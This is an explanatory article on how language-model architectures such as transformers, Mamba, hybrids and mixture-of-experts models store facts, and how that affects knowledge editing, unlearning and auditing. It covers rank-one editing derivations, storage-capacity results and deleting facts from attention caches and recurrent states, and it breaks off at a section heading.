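# Does a language model's architecture affect how safely its knowledge can be changed or removed after training?

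## How language models store facts, and what it takes to change them safely

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve these predictions. In the process, the weights come to store a great deal of information about the world. Some of that information is wrong or goes out of date, and some is private or dangerous, so a developer may want to correct or remove it. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do for every change, so researchers have developed ways to alter a model after training.

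A model's architecture is the fixed layout of its computation, as distinct from its training data, training objective and learned weights. The best-known architecture is the transformer. Other designs replace some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones, split its weights among separate "experts", or add large lookup tables. These choices affect where a model can store a fact and how that fact reaches an answer, so they may also affect how cleanly a developer can correct the fact, remove it, or check that it is gone.

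Researchers studying this question usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The same triple can be used to compare architectures.

### The Eiffel Tower in a transformer

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two terms. In the notation of *ManiEdit* (2026), a paper on editing methods, the hidden state after layer *l* is

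*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *a*ₗ comes from attention and *m*ₗ from the MLP, or feed-forward part. Attention reads earlier tokens directly and brings information from them to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It has two main weight matrices: one turns the incoming vector into a pattern of activity, the "key", and the other turns that pattern into an output vector, the "value". Many researchers therefore treat the MLP as an associative memory, in which a key for "Eiffel Tower" calls up a value that carries attributes of the tower, Paris among them.

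*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) summarizes Geva and colleagues' influential account of how models recall facts. At the last token of the subject, "Tower", MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about the subject to the hidden state. At the last token of the prompt, "in", attention layers then extract the attribute that matches the relation, and the model outputs "Paris".

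The account does not fit all transformers equally well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, the early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do. So an editing method that assumes the MLPs hold the facts may work better on some transformers than on others.

### Weights and running memory

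A transformer also stores information temporarily while it processes a text. Each attention layer saves a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, and together these form the KV cache. The model computes these vectors from the text, and they are separate from the MLP's keys and values. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome last year and then asks where it is, the model can answer "Rome" from the cache while its weights still encode Paris. The next user starts with an empty cache, so the model answers "Paris."

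A language model keeps the knowledge in its weights across conversations, but it keeps information in its running memory only while it processes the text that information came from. Most methods for changing a trained model target the weights. A model can still repeat a fact that has been removed from its weights if a prompt or a retrieved document supplies it.

Architectures differ most visibly in their running memory. A recurrent model keeps no record of each earlier token. It carries a state of fixed size and updates it at every step. State-space models, the recurrent type that matters most here, use an update of the form

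*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ,  *y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ

where *A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets what the new token *x*ₜ writes into it, and *C* sets what the layer reads out. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the input itself control these quantities, so that the model can keep a relevant token and skip filler. In the simplest case their update becomes *h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *x*ₜ, with a gate *g*ₜ between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 leaves the state as it was, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the current token.

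Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) needs 512 MiB of memory to cover about 32,000 tokens, while one of their recurrent layers needs 1.05 MiB at any length. But a state-space layer inevitably loses some detail, according to *Priming* (2026), because it compresses the whole history into one matrix, whereas attention stores every key-value pair exactly.

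Mamba also differs from a transformer in its weights, because it has no separate MLPs. Of the three main weight matrices in each block, one feeds the path that carries information between tokens, one feeds a gate, and one writes the result back into the hidden state. A fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location therefore has to lie in matrices that together do the work of attention and MLPs. Even so, Sen Sharma and colleagues found a route similar to a transformer's in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. The outputs of early and middle blocks had strong effects at the last subject token, and blocks around layers 43 to 48 carried information about the subject to later tokens.

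An architecture can be good at storing facts in its weights but poor at retrieving facts from a prompt. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that linear models, a group of recurrent designs that includes Mamba-2, could hold about 40% more knowledge in their weights than transformers under matched conditions. In *Part 4.2* (2025), Allen-Zhu gave larger models a few short statements about birth years, mixed with 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Every linear model scored below the transformers of its size. How well a model finds facts in its prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it stores facts in its weights.

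### Hybrids, which have two running memories

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent ones. Olmo Hybrid, for example, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer but otherwise keeps a transformer's layout, including the MLPs. Its weights can therefore supply "Paris" much as a transformer's do. But a fact from the prompt enters both the attention cache and the recurrent state.

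Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the roles of the attention cache and the recurrent state by deleting one of them after the model had read a text. They tested small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an item from the text. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero. When the task was to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of normal performance and the cache alone about 1%. The researchers then combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. On at least 99% of items, the model took the looked-up value from the first text and the language from the second.

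That division of labor is probably less strict than the zero suggests. Deleting a whole memory puts a model in a condition that never occurred in training, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the collapse. *The Key Handoff* (2026) describes a gentler intervention on the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer. Swapping a stored location inside those layers' memory shifted the answer toward the new location in all four hybrids tested, so recurrent layers can look up a specific fact too. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) supports a difference of degree. In Qwen3.5, disabling attention did more harm on retrieval questions, while disabling the recurrent layers did more harm to general text prediction. Removing a fact from a hybrid's running memory therefore requires clearing it from both the attention memory and the recurrent memory.

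### Experts, conditional memory and outside databases

Some architectures change where a model can store long-term knowledge. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model grow without a matching rise in computation. One baseline MoE model in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had about 5.7 billion parameters and activated 568 million of them per token. The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, so a change in routing can bypass an expert that a developer altered. This complicates removing knowledge, even though experts look like natural compartments for it.

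Conditional memory is a large table of learned vectors inside the model. In Engram, a version built by Cheng and colleagues, a fixed formula called a hash turns the last few tokens into row numbers in the table. The model fetches those rows, and a gate scales them down when they fit the context poorly. Because the row numbers depend only on the input tokens, anyone can work out in advance which rows a phrase such as "Eiffel Tower" will fetch. Different phrases can map to the same row, so Engram uses several hashes to limit such collisions. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat a pure MoE model with equal parameters and computation by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning test. The table evidently does more than store facts, so a developer cannot assume that deleting rows affects only facts.

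An external database stores documents or records separately from the model. Software searches it and passes the results to the model, usually as part of the prompt. An operator can correct a record without changing the model's weights, but the weights may still hold the old fact.

### Editing, unlearning and auditing

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York instead of Paris. Some methods fine-tune the model (train it further for a short time) under constraints, train a separate network to produce edits, or add a memory for corrections. Others rewrite the model's weights directly. Rank-one editing, for example, adds one simple correction to a single weight matrix.

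In unlearning, developers specify a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. This is a harder goal than editing, because an edited model can output "New York" while still containing plenty of information about the tower's real location.

Auditing means checking what knowledge a model contains before or after a change. An auditor may ask the model questions, inspect its internal activity, or try to recover removed knowledge. Without an audit before the change, nobody can tell whether a model that fails a question has lost the answer or never had it.

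A safe change has to meet several conditions:

- Efficacy: the change works on its own prompt. In the usual test of an edit, the model must give "New York" a higher probability than "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in".
- Generalization: it also works when someone words the question differently.
- Specificity: other facts stay as they were. The Louvre should still be in Paris.
- General ability: the model still writes, reasons and answers unrelated questions as well as before.
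- Durability: the change survives later edits and further training.
- Resistance to relearning: a little fine-tuning does not quickly bring removed knowledge back. This matters most when outsiders can download the weights.

Early work on editing mostly measured efficacy, generalization and specificity, often combining them into one score. These tests are fairly lenient. The efficacy test compares only two candidate answers, so an edit can pass even when the model's most likely answer is neither of them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reviewing earlier work, cites evidence that edits which succeed on their own prompts can do worse when people ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or when many edits are made in sequence. It also lists benchmarks that test whether a model applies the consequences of an edit. For example, a model that places the tower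 in New York should also place it in the United States. *ManiEdit* adds that existing methods can lose earlier edits and damage general ability over a long series of edits. A developer who corrects facts every week would face that problem even if each edit tested well when it was made.

Studies in this area often use three benchmarks. CounterFact contains about 20,000 requests to replace a true fact with a false one, along with rewordings and neighboring facts for checking each edit. In TOFU, models learn about invented authors and then forget some of them, which makes it practical to train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a successful method lowers a model's WMDP score while leaving its other scores intact.

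### Three meanings of "localized"

An architecture would help with all of this if it kept each piece of knowledge in a small, known place. Researchers often call knowledge "localized", but they use the word for three different properties.

Knowledge can be localized in three senses. It can be readable from a small part of the model. For example, a simple classifier might recover "Paris" from the hidden state at one layer. It can be localized causally, meaning that disturbing a small part, such as by switching off a few units or replacing their activity, changes the model's answer. And it can be localized for editing, meaning that someone can change it by rewriting the weights of a small part. Each sense also depends on what counts as a small part, because information spread over thousands of neurons may still lie along a single direction in the space of their combined activity.

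A model may be able to report an instruction without following it. Afendulev and colleagues found this in hybrid models, although their example concerns running memory rather than stored facts. After reading an instruction to answer only in French, a model that kept just its attention cache could correctly name French as the requested language, but it still answered an ordinary English question in English.

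A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Sen Sharma and colleagues could insert new facts into Mamba by rewriting any one of the three matrices in a block, at a range of layers, so success at one site doesn't show that the original fact was stored only there. The rewrite may override the old fact later in the computation. That is enough for a correction but may not be enough for removal, because the old information could still be readable at an earlier point. Causal tracing, which restores or replaces internal activity and measures the effect on the answer, can identify one site even when edits work better at another.

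An architecture with separate experts or tables gives developers visible units to examine, but someone still has to show that the knowledge can be read from those units and nowhere else, that the model's answer depends on them, and that changing them meets the conditions above.

### Why comparing released models rarely isolates architecture

If an edit works better in a transformer than in Mamba, the architecture might be the reason. But the two models may also have been trained on different data, split names into different tokens, or differed in size and length of training, and one may have produced the fact more reliably before the edit. The editing method can also bias the comparison if its designers developed it on transformers.

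Mamba and Pythia, a family of transformers, are a better pair than most for comparing architectures. They share a tokenizer, a dataset and a training length of 300 billion tokens, and Sen Sharma and colleagues compared versions of about equal size. But Gu and Dao trained Mamba with an improved recipe that included a peak learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) five times the standard value for GPT-3. When they applied this recipe to Hyena, another architecture, the recipe alone produced a large gain. Some of Mamba's lead over Pythia may therefore come from training rather than from its state-space layers, and any difference in how the two models respond to edits may also come partly from training.

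Nvidia made an early attempt at a more closely matched comparison. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) tested a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens of training. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) points out that the transformer and the hybrid also differ in normalization, how they represent word order, attention type and activation function. Li and Merrill conclude that comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of recurrence.

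Their main comparison uses Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which are more closely matched. The two models share a tokenizer and nearly the same data and training recipe, but they still differ slightly. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and 30 attention heads per layer instead of 32. It was also trained with a larger batch size in the middle phase of training.

Allen-Zhu's work suggests how much such details can matter. In academic-scale runs, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation alone could move benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4%. In the larger study of 64 training runs, careful tuning lifted an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer 2.5 points above Nvidia's transformer baseline on the same data and budget. The study's own architectural change, a lightweight link between neighboring tokens, added only 0.8 to 1.5 points to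 transformers, though on a slightly different set of tests.

To compare the models fairly, Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for each one and used the same training text, tokenizer, depth and width for all models of a given size. He also gave the linear models recurrent memories of matching size. The linear models still took two to three times as many training steps as the transformers, with correspondingly smaller batches. A single training run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, excluding any later work to edit or remove facts.

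## Theory: facts stored by addition in weights and in running memory

A single matrix can store many facts at once. Represent each subject by a vector *k*, the key, and what the model should recall about it by a vector *v*, the value. If the key has length 1, the matrix *v k*ᵀ returns *v* when it multiplies *k*. To store more facts, add their matrices together:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

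Such a matrix is an associative memory, an idea that goes back to papers by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. Looking up the first fact gives

*W k*₁ = *v*₁ + (*k*₂·*k*₁)*v*₂ + … + (*k*ₙ·*k*₁)*v*ₙ

The result contains the right value plus a share of every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with the key being looked up. Only keys at right angles avoid this interference. Much of the theory of editing and deletion follows from the overlap between keys.

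### Deriving the rank-one edit

Every linear layer maps input vectors to output vectors, so researchers can treat a trained layer as an associative memory and ask how to change one entry, even though language models aren't built by adding facts to a matrix one at a time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does this for the second matrix of a transformer's MLP, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

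Let the columns of *K* be the keys already in use and the columns of *V* their values. Suppose training has found the *W* that minimizes the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

*W C* = *V K*ᵀ,  where *C* = *K K*ᵀ

*C* is the covariance of the existing keys, without subtraction of the mean. An editor now wants a matrix *W*′ that returns a new value *v*′ for the key *k* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible. Imposing the condition *W*′*k* = *v*′ with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ changes the equation to

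*W*′*C* = *V K*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, so *W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ. The condition *W*′*k* = *v*′ then fixes Λ, and the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *W k*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The added matrix is a column times a row, which makes it rank-one. The column, *v*′ − *Wk*, is the change the editor wants, and the row determines how far that change spreads to other keys. The overall scale of *C* cancels, so a sample of text is enough to estimate *C*. Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia.

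Even if a real network has not reached the best fit that the derivation assumes, the formula still gives the update that satisfies *W*′*k* = *v*′ with the smallest total change to the layer's outputs on the existing keys. The derivation requires only a matrix that multiplies a vector, not attention, tokens or MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues could apply it to Mamba's projection matrices. A lookup table is the special case in which keys never overlap and an edit changes a single row.

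Architecture matters more for the choice of *k* and *v*′. Meng and colleagues took *k* from the MLP's internal activity at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 short random prefixes. They used gradient descent through the rest of the model to find a *v*′ that made the new object likely. They also penalized changes in how the model continued phrases such as "Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty was necessary because the key represents only the subject. The same value vector carries the tower's location, its height and everything else the layer contributes about it, so changing the location without the penalty could disturb the rest.

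### A worked example with two keys

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional keys, and an editor changes the value for *k*₁ = (1, 0). A second fact has the key *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). By the formula, the output for any other key *q* moves by this fraction of the intended change:

(*q*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

If *C* is the identity matrix, the fraction for *k*₂ is the plain overlap, 0.6. Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would then shift the output for the second subject in the same direction, by 60% as much.

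Now suppose the layer uses *k*₂ often, so that *C* = *k*₂*k*₂ᵀ + 0.01 *I*. Then *C*⁻¹*k*₁ is proportional to (0.65, −0.48), which is nearly perpendicular to *k*₂. The fraction becomes (0.6 × 0.65 − 0.8 × 0.48) / 0.65 = 0.006 / 0.65, or about 0.9%, and the edit still gives *k*₁ exactly the new value.

Two more keys illustrate the drawbacks of this protection. The key (0.96, 0.28) could come from a rewording of the edited fact, and (0.8, −0.6) could belong to a subject that rarely appears in the text used to estimate *C*.

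| Key | Shift if *C* = *I* | Shift if *C* = *k*₂*k*₂ᵀ + 0.01 *I* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), a common fact | 60% | 0.9% |
| (0.96, 0.28), a rewording | 96% | 75% |
| (0.8, −0.6), a rare fact | 80% | 124% |

The covariance *C* protects common keys by pushing the change into directions that the sample seldom used. This can damage a rare fact more than using no covariance at all, and a rewording of the edited fact may receive less of the correction. Generalization and specificity both depend on the overlap between keys after *C* has reweighted it. A benchmark that checks only well-known neighboring facts would miss damage to rare ones.

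If *C* stays fixed at its original estimate during repeated edits, it doesn't protect the facts that earlier edits inserted. In the example, a later edit to the key (0.8, −0.6) would shift the new value at (1, 0) by 80% of the later change. This may be one reason why long series of edits lose earlier ones. Adding *k*₁*k*₁ᵀ to *C* before the second edit reduces the shift only to 59%, because a two-dimensional space can have at most two independent keys, not three.

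*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the method to many facts at once. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and *R* holds the desired changes, the update to a layer is

Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ(*C* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This method, MEMIT, minimizes one squared error over both old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME requires an exact fit to the new value, whereas MEMIT allows a close one. With the weighted *C* above and a single edit, MEMIT would make 98.5% of the requested change at *k*₁.

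Both methods add a term to the old matrix, so anyone who knows that term can subtract it to recover the old matrix. The edit may also leave a mark that is recognizable without knowing the term. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one structure of ROME's update to identify which layer was edited, and uses the edited matrix to identify the relation involved. Such traces are acceptable when correcting a fact, but they are a problem for someone trying to hide that the fact was ever there.

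### How many facts fit, and in which layers

A matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can hold only *d* facts if all the keys are at right angles. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that it can hold far more if the keys are random directions. Their construction, the sum at the start of this section, recalls *N* facts correctly with high probability as long as *d*² exceeds *N* by a logarithmic factor. For *d* = 4,096, that raises the limit from about 4,000 facts to on the order of 17 million, before the logarithmic factor. Two random keys of that size typically overlap by only 1 or 2%, and the model only has to pick the candidate answer nearest to the output, so it can tolerate a good deal of interference.

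The extra capacity therefore comes from letting keys overlap. A layer near its limit has no free directions in which an editor could change one fact without changing any other output. This is an inference from the proof, which concerns storage, but it suggests a trade-off between efficient storage and clean removal.

Nichani and colleagues proved a similar result for an MLP, whose capacity grows with its width times *d*. They then studied where a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP could store facts. In their task, a subject token and a relation token appear among random noise tokens, and the model must output the correct object. They constructed two transformers that always answer correctly.

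In one design, attention picks out the subject and relation and passes on the sum of their vectors, and the MLP maps that sum to the answer. The other design has no MLP and stores the facts in the matrices that attention uses to turn tokens into output. The subject "Eiffel Tower" adds weight to every object connected with it, such as Paris and the year 1889, and the relation "located in" adds weight to every place. Only Paris gets weight from both, so the model outputs Paris. No single entry holds the full triple of subject, relation and object. Deleting Paris from the relation's contribution would affect everything else located in Paris, so the change has to be made in the subject's contribution, which also carries the tower's other attributes.

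Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The number of facts they could learn grew in line with their total parameter count across many model shapes. On a dataset with 32 subjects and 32 relations, Nichani and colleagues could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as attention stayed large enough to filter out the noise. They also proved that no storage method could do better by more than logarithmic factors. These results all concern one-layer models with fixed random embeddings, and the paper leaves open whether larger models store particular facts in attention or in MLPs.

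In their analysis of training, a simplified model learned the relations before the subjects, so for a while it answered a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country. A model could behave the same way if removal erased only the subject's contribution. Its answer would be wrong but plausible, and a test that checked only for fluent, on-topic output might not detect the change.

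In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much deeper models store by training transformers on invented biographies. Each person's attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. From each model's prediction errors on these attributes, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter once each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain.

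Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the layers:

- After 1,000 exposures, transformers with no MLPs at all still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter. Attention layers can therefore hold facts in practice as well as in theory.
- After 100 exposures, removing the MLPs cut capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them to a quarter of their size made little difference.
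- Gated MLPs, the type in Llama and Mistral models, stored about 1.3 times less than standard ones after 100 exposures and about the same after 1,000.
- MoE models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than dense models of the same total size after 1,000 exposures, while using 8.8% of their parameters for each token.

Training data had a larger effect than any of these. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity to store useful facts seen 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20.

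A later paper, *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025), estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. It aimed to measure everything a model retains about a particular dataset, and removed any general patterns the model could learn instead. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this estimate with the earlier one into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, though the two estimates measure somewhat different things.

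In *Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu found that linear models hold about 40% more knowledge than transformers when every model sees each fact 100 times and has extra links between neighboring tokens. In the earlier study, differences among transformers mostly vanished after 1,000 exposures, so the 40% may reflect how quickly models learn rare facts more than how many they can eventually hold. With 100 exposures, an MoE model with 32 experts could acquire a tenth as much knowledge as a dense model, and the extra links recovered at least half of the loss.

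Capacity results give someone who wants to remove a fact no reason to assume that it lies only in the MLPs. They also suggest that storage is dense. Allen-Zhu and Li could round each weight to 8 bits with no loss of knowledge, so facts took up about a quarter of the space in the rounded weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Subtracting a fact from a recurrent state

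If a matrix is a sum of facts, subtracting *v k*ᵀ for an unwanted fact would in principle delete it, but for trained weights nobody knows the right term. Training adds up many small updates, and each one depends on the weights that all the previous updates produced. Subtracting the updates from one document therefore does not give the model that training would have produced without that document.

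Running memory is more promising, because the model computes each write from text that an operator can still read. In its simplest form, a linear recurrent layer keeps a matrix *S* and adds one product per token:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

The running memory is also an associative memory, built while the model reads. An operator who knows *v*ₜ and *k*ₜ can subtract their product from it without changing any other write.

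In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) tested this kind of subtraction in a model that reads text byte by byte. He attached an associative memory to a small recurrent network and placed five invented facts in each text. To erase one, he recomputed its writes from the text and subtracted them. Recall of the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, where chance was 3.8%, while recall of the other facts was 84.1%. On texts four times as long as any in training, recall of the erased fact fell from 81.0% to 3.1%. It also stayed at chance when he read the memory alone, so the rest of the network was not masking a fact that was still stored there. He also used subtraction to trace answers to their source. He removed each fact in turn, and for every correct byte, the removal that hurt the answer most was that of the right fact.

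The result shows that exact deletion is possible, but this design was unusually favorable to it. The models had at most about half a million parameters. The memory's keys came from fixed random vectors for the last seven bytes, so they never depended on earlier content. The memory's output went straight to the final prediction, with no later layer to copy it elsewhere. The recurrent network alone recalled almost nothing, so there was only one copy of each fact to erase.

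In larger models, several things get in the way. One is decay. Gated linear attention, a common recurrent design, shrinks the old state before each write:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ Diag(*α*ₜ) + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

If every *α* is 0.9, a write keeps 35% of its strength after ten more tokens. Subtracting the original write at that point would leave a negative copy at 65% strength. An operator has to apply the same decay to the write before subtracting it, and so needs a record of the gates.

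Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3-Next and many other hybrids use, adds a correction step known as the delta rule:

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

The layer looks up what its memory currently returns for *k*ₜ and writes only the difference between that and *v*ₜ. When *α* and *β* equal 1 and the key has length 1, this is the ROME formula with *C* = *I*. The layer therefore makes a small rank-one edit at every token, without a covariance term to protect the values stored under other keys.

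The two keys from the worked example show why this complicates deletion. Suppose the state holds a value *p* at (1, 0), and the layer then writes *r* at (0.6, 0.8). Because the keys overlap, the layer first removes 0.6 *p* along the second key. If an operator then subtracts *r* along that key, reading the first key returns *p* at 64% of its original strength. To undo the write completely, the operator would also have to restore the 0.6 *p* that the layer removed.

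The algebra describes what such a layer can do, but a trained model may use the layer differently. In *Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu compared gated linear attention with the delta-rule design under closely matched conditions. When both had direct links between neighboring tokens, their training losses were nearly the same, and the delta rule was not consistently better at recalling facts from the prompt. He questions whether the delta rule corrects stored content or mostly helps mix nearby tokens.

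Depth is a bigger obstacle to removing a fact than either kind of update. A model has many recurrent layers, and each computes its keys, values and gates from the output of the layer below. Once a fact has influenced that output, it also affects what the next layer writes for later tokens. Subtracting the fact's own write from each layer doesn't undo its effect on those later writes.

### Deleting a passage from an attention cache

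In the notation of *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the KV cache is a pair of matrices with one row per token. To read from it, an attention layer compares a query vector *q* with every key, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ

Deleting a row removes that token's value exactly and requires no correction for interference between keys. The remaining attention weights increase so that they again sum to 1.

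The rows are stored separately, but their contents can depend on earlier tokens. The equations of Meng and colleagues show that each hidden state in a transformer depends on the states of all earlier tokens in the layer below. For example, suppose a prompt reads, "The Eiffel Tower moved to Rome last year. Tourists there eat gelato." By the middle layers, the hidden state for "there" may contain information about Rome, and the cache stores keys and values made from that state. Deleting the first sentence's rows does not change those keys and values. In a standard transformer, only the first layer's rows avoid this problem, because they depend only on the token and its position. The equations do not give how much information later rows contain about earlier tokens, which will vary with the text and the model.

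A more reliable method is to return to the memory from before the unwanted passage and reprocess the text that follows it. Tokens depend only on what came before them, so this earlier memory is unaffected by the passage. For a transformer, an operator can drop every row from the start of the passage onward. For a recurrent model, the operator needs a saved copy of the state from just before the passage, which takes little storage because the state is small. A hybrid requires both steps. The method works for any architecture, but reprocessing takes computation, and the operator must also remove later text that repeats the fact, including the model's own replies.

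### Recall from the prompt in hybrids

Partial deletion is particularly risky in hybrid models because recall depends on both attention and recurrent layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers construct the query that attention then uses to search its cache. *The Key Handoff* follows this process in a two-step question: if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, where is the ball? The model has to work out "Alice" before it can find "garden".

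The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of one story into another story, in which Alice was in a different place. The model would name the place from the first story if the state carried a finished answer, or Alice's place in the second story if the state carried Alice as a key. In sequential hybrids, recurrent layers carried the key forward until an attention layer used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention, and those four accounted for 95% of the conversion from key to answer on one task.

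Information can stay readable in a model after it has stopped affecting the output, which matters for deletion. Once attention had used the key, the key had less effect on the answer, and no measurable effect where no attention layers followed. A simple linear classifier could still read the key from the hidden state in all twelve models. Rewriting a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer shifted the answer in four hybrids but not in three others. In those four, it multiplied the new fact's odds by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained the difference, so an operator would have to test each model.

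The position of the attention layers matters as well as their number. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* (ICML 2026) compared 340-million-parameter hybrids that differed in where attention was placed. Placement determined whether a hybrid could recall facts from its prompt at all, but it hardly changed standard language-modeling scores. In the hybrids that could recall facts, the recalled information appeared abruptly at a particular layer and depended on a small set of attention heads. The paper found the same concentration in Olmo Hybrid. Switching off those heads might stop a model from repeating a fact, but the fact would still be in its memory.

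For the same reason, a model's failure to recall a fact is poor evidence that the fact was deleted. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, every model scored at least 99% when the prompt contained no unrelated text. With 2,000 unrelated tokens mixed in, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97%. Allen-Zhu attributes the failures to errors in compressing and retrieving information, so some of what a model fails to report may still be present. Lack of space is unlikely to be the cause, because the facts in a retrieval task from *Part 4.1* needed fewer than 1,700 bits, and Allen-Zhu notes that the Mamba-2 model's recurrent state contained about 1.2 million numbers.

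Recall scores also depend on the test. The same linear models scored above 99% at finding a conspicuous "magic number" among 500 tokens of other text, but as low as 72.5% on ordinary birth years at that length. An auditor who planted a conspicuous sentence to check recall would overestimate how reliably the model retrieves ordinary facts.

### Deleting context leaves the weights as they were

None of these operations on running memory changes what a model learned in training. If a deleted private or dangerous passage was also in the training data, the model may still be able to reproduce its contents from the weights.

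Models may also use different internal mechanisms for knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2026) studied function vectors, which are internal signals that represent a task the model has inferred from examples in its prompt. In transformers, state-space models and hybrids, these signals mattered more when the task required knowledge from the weights than when the answer depended on understanding the prompt. The signals were mainly in attention and Mamba layers, and the researchers suspect that Mamba-2 relies on another mechanism. A successful deletion test on facts in the prompt therefore cannot replace a test of the weights, which has to begin with an empty context.

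## Tracing and editing the same facts in a transformer and in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues made the closest comparison so far of how a transformer (Pythia-2.8b) and a recurrent model (Mamba-2.8b) store facts in their weights. They gave both models short prompts, such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", that could be completed correctly only with knowledge from training. They then traced which internal activity produced the answer, and rewrote facts one at a time.

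### How well the two models match

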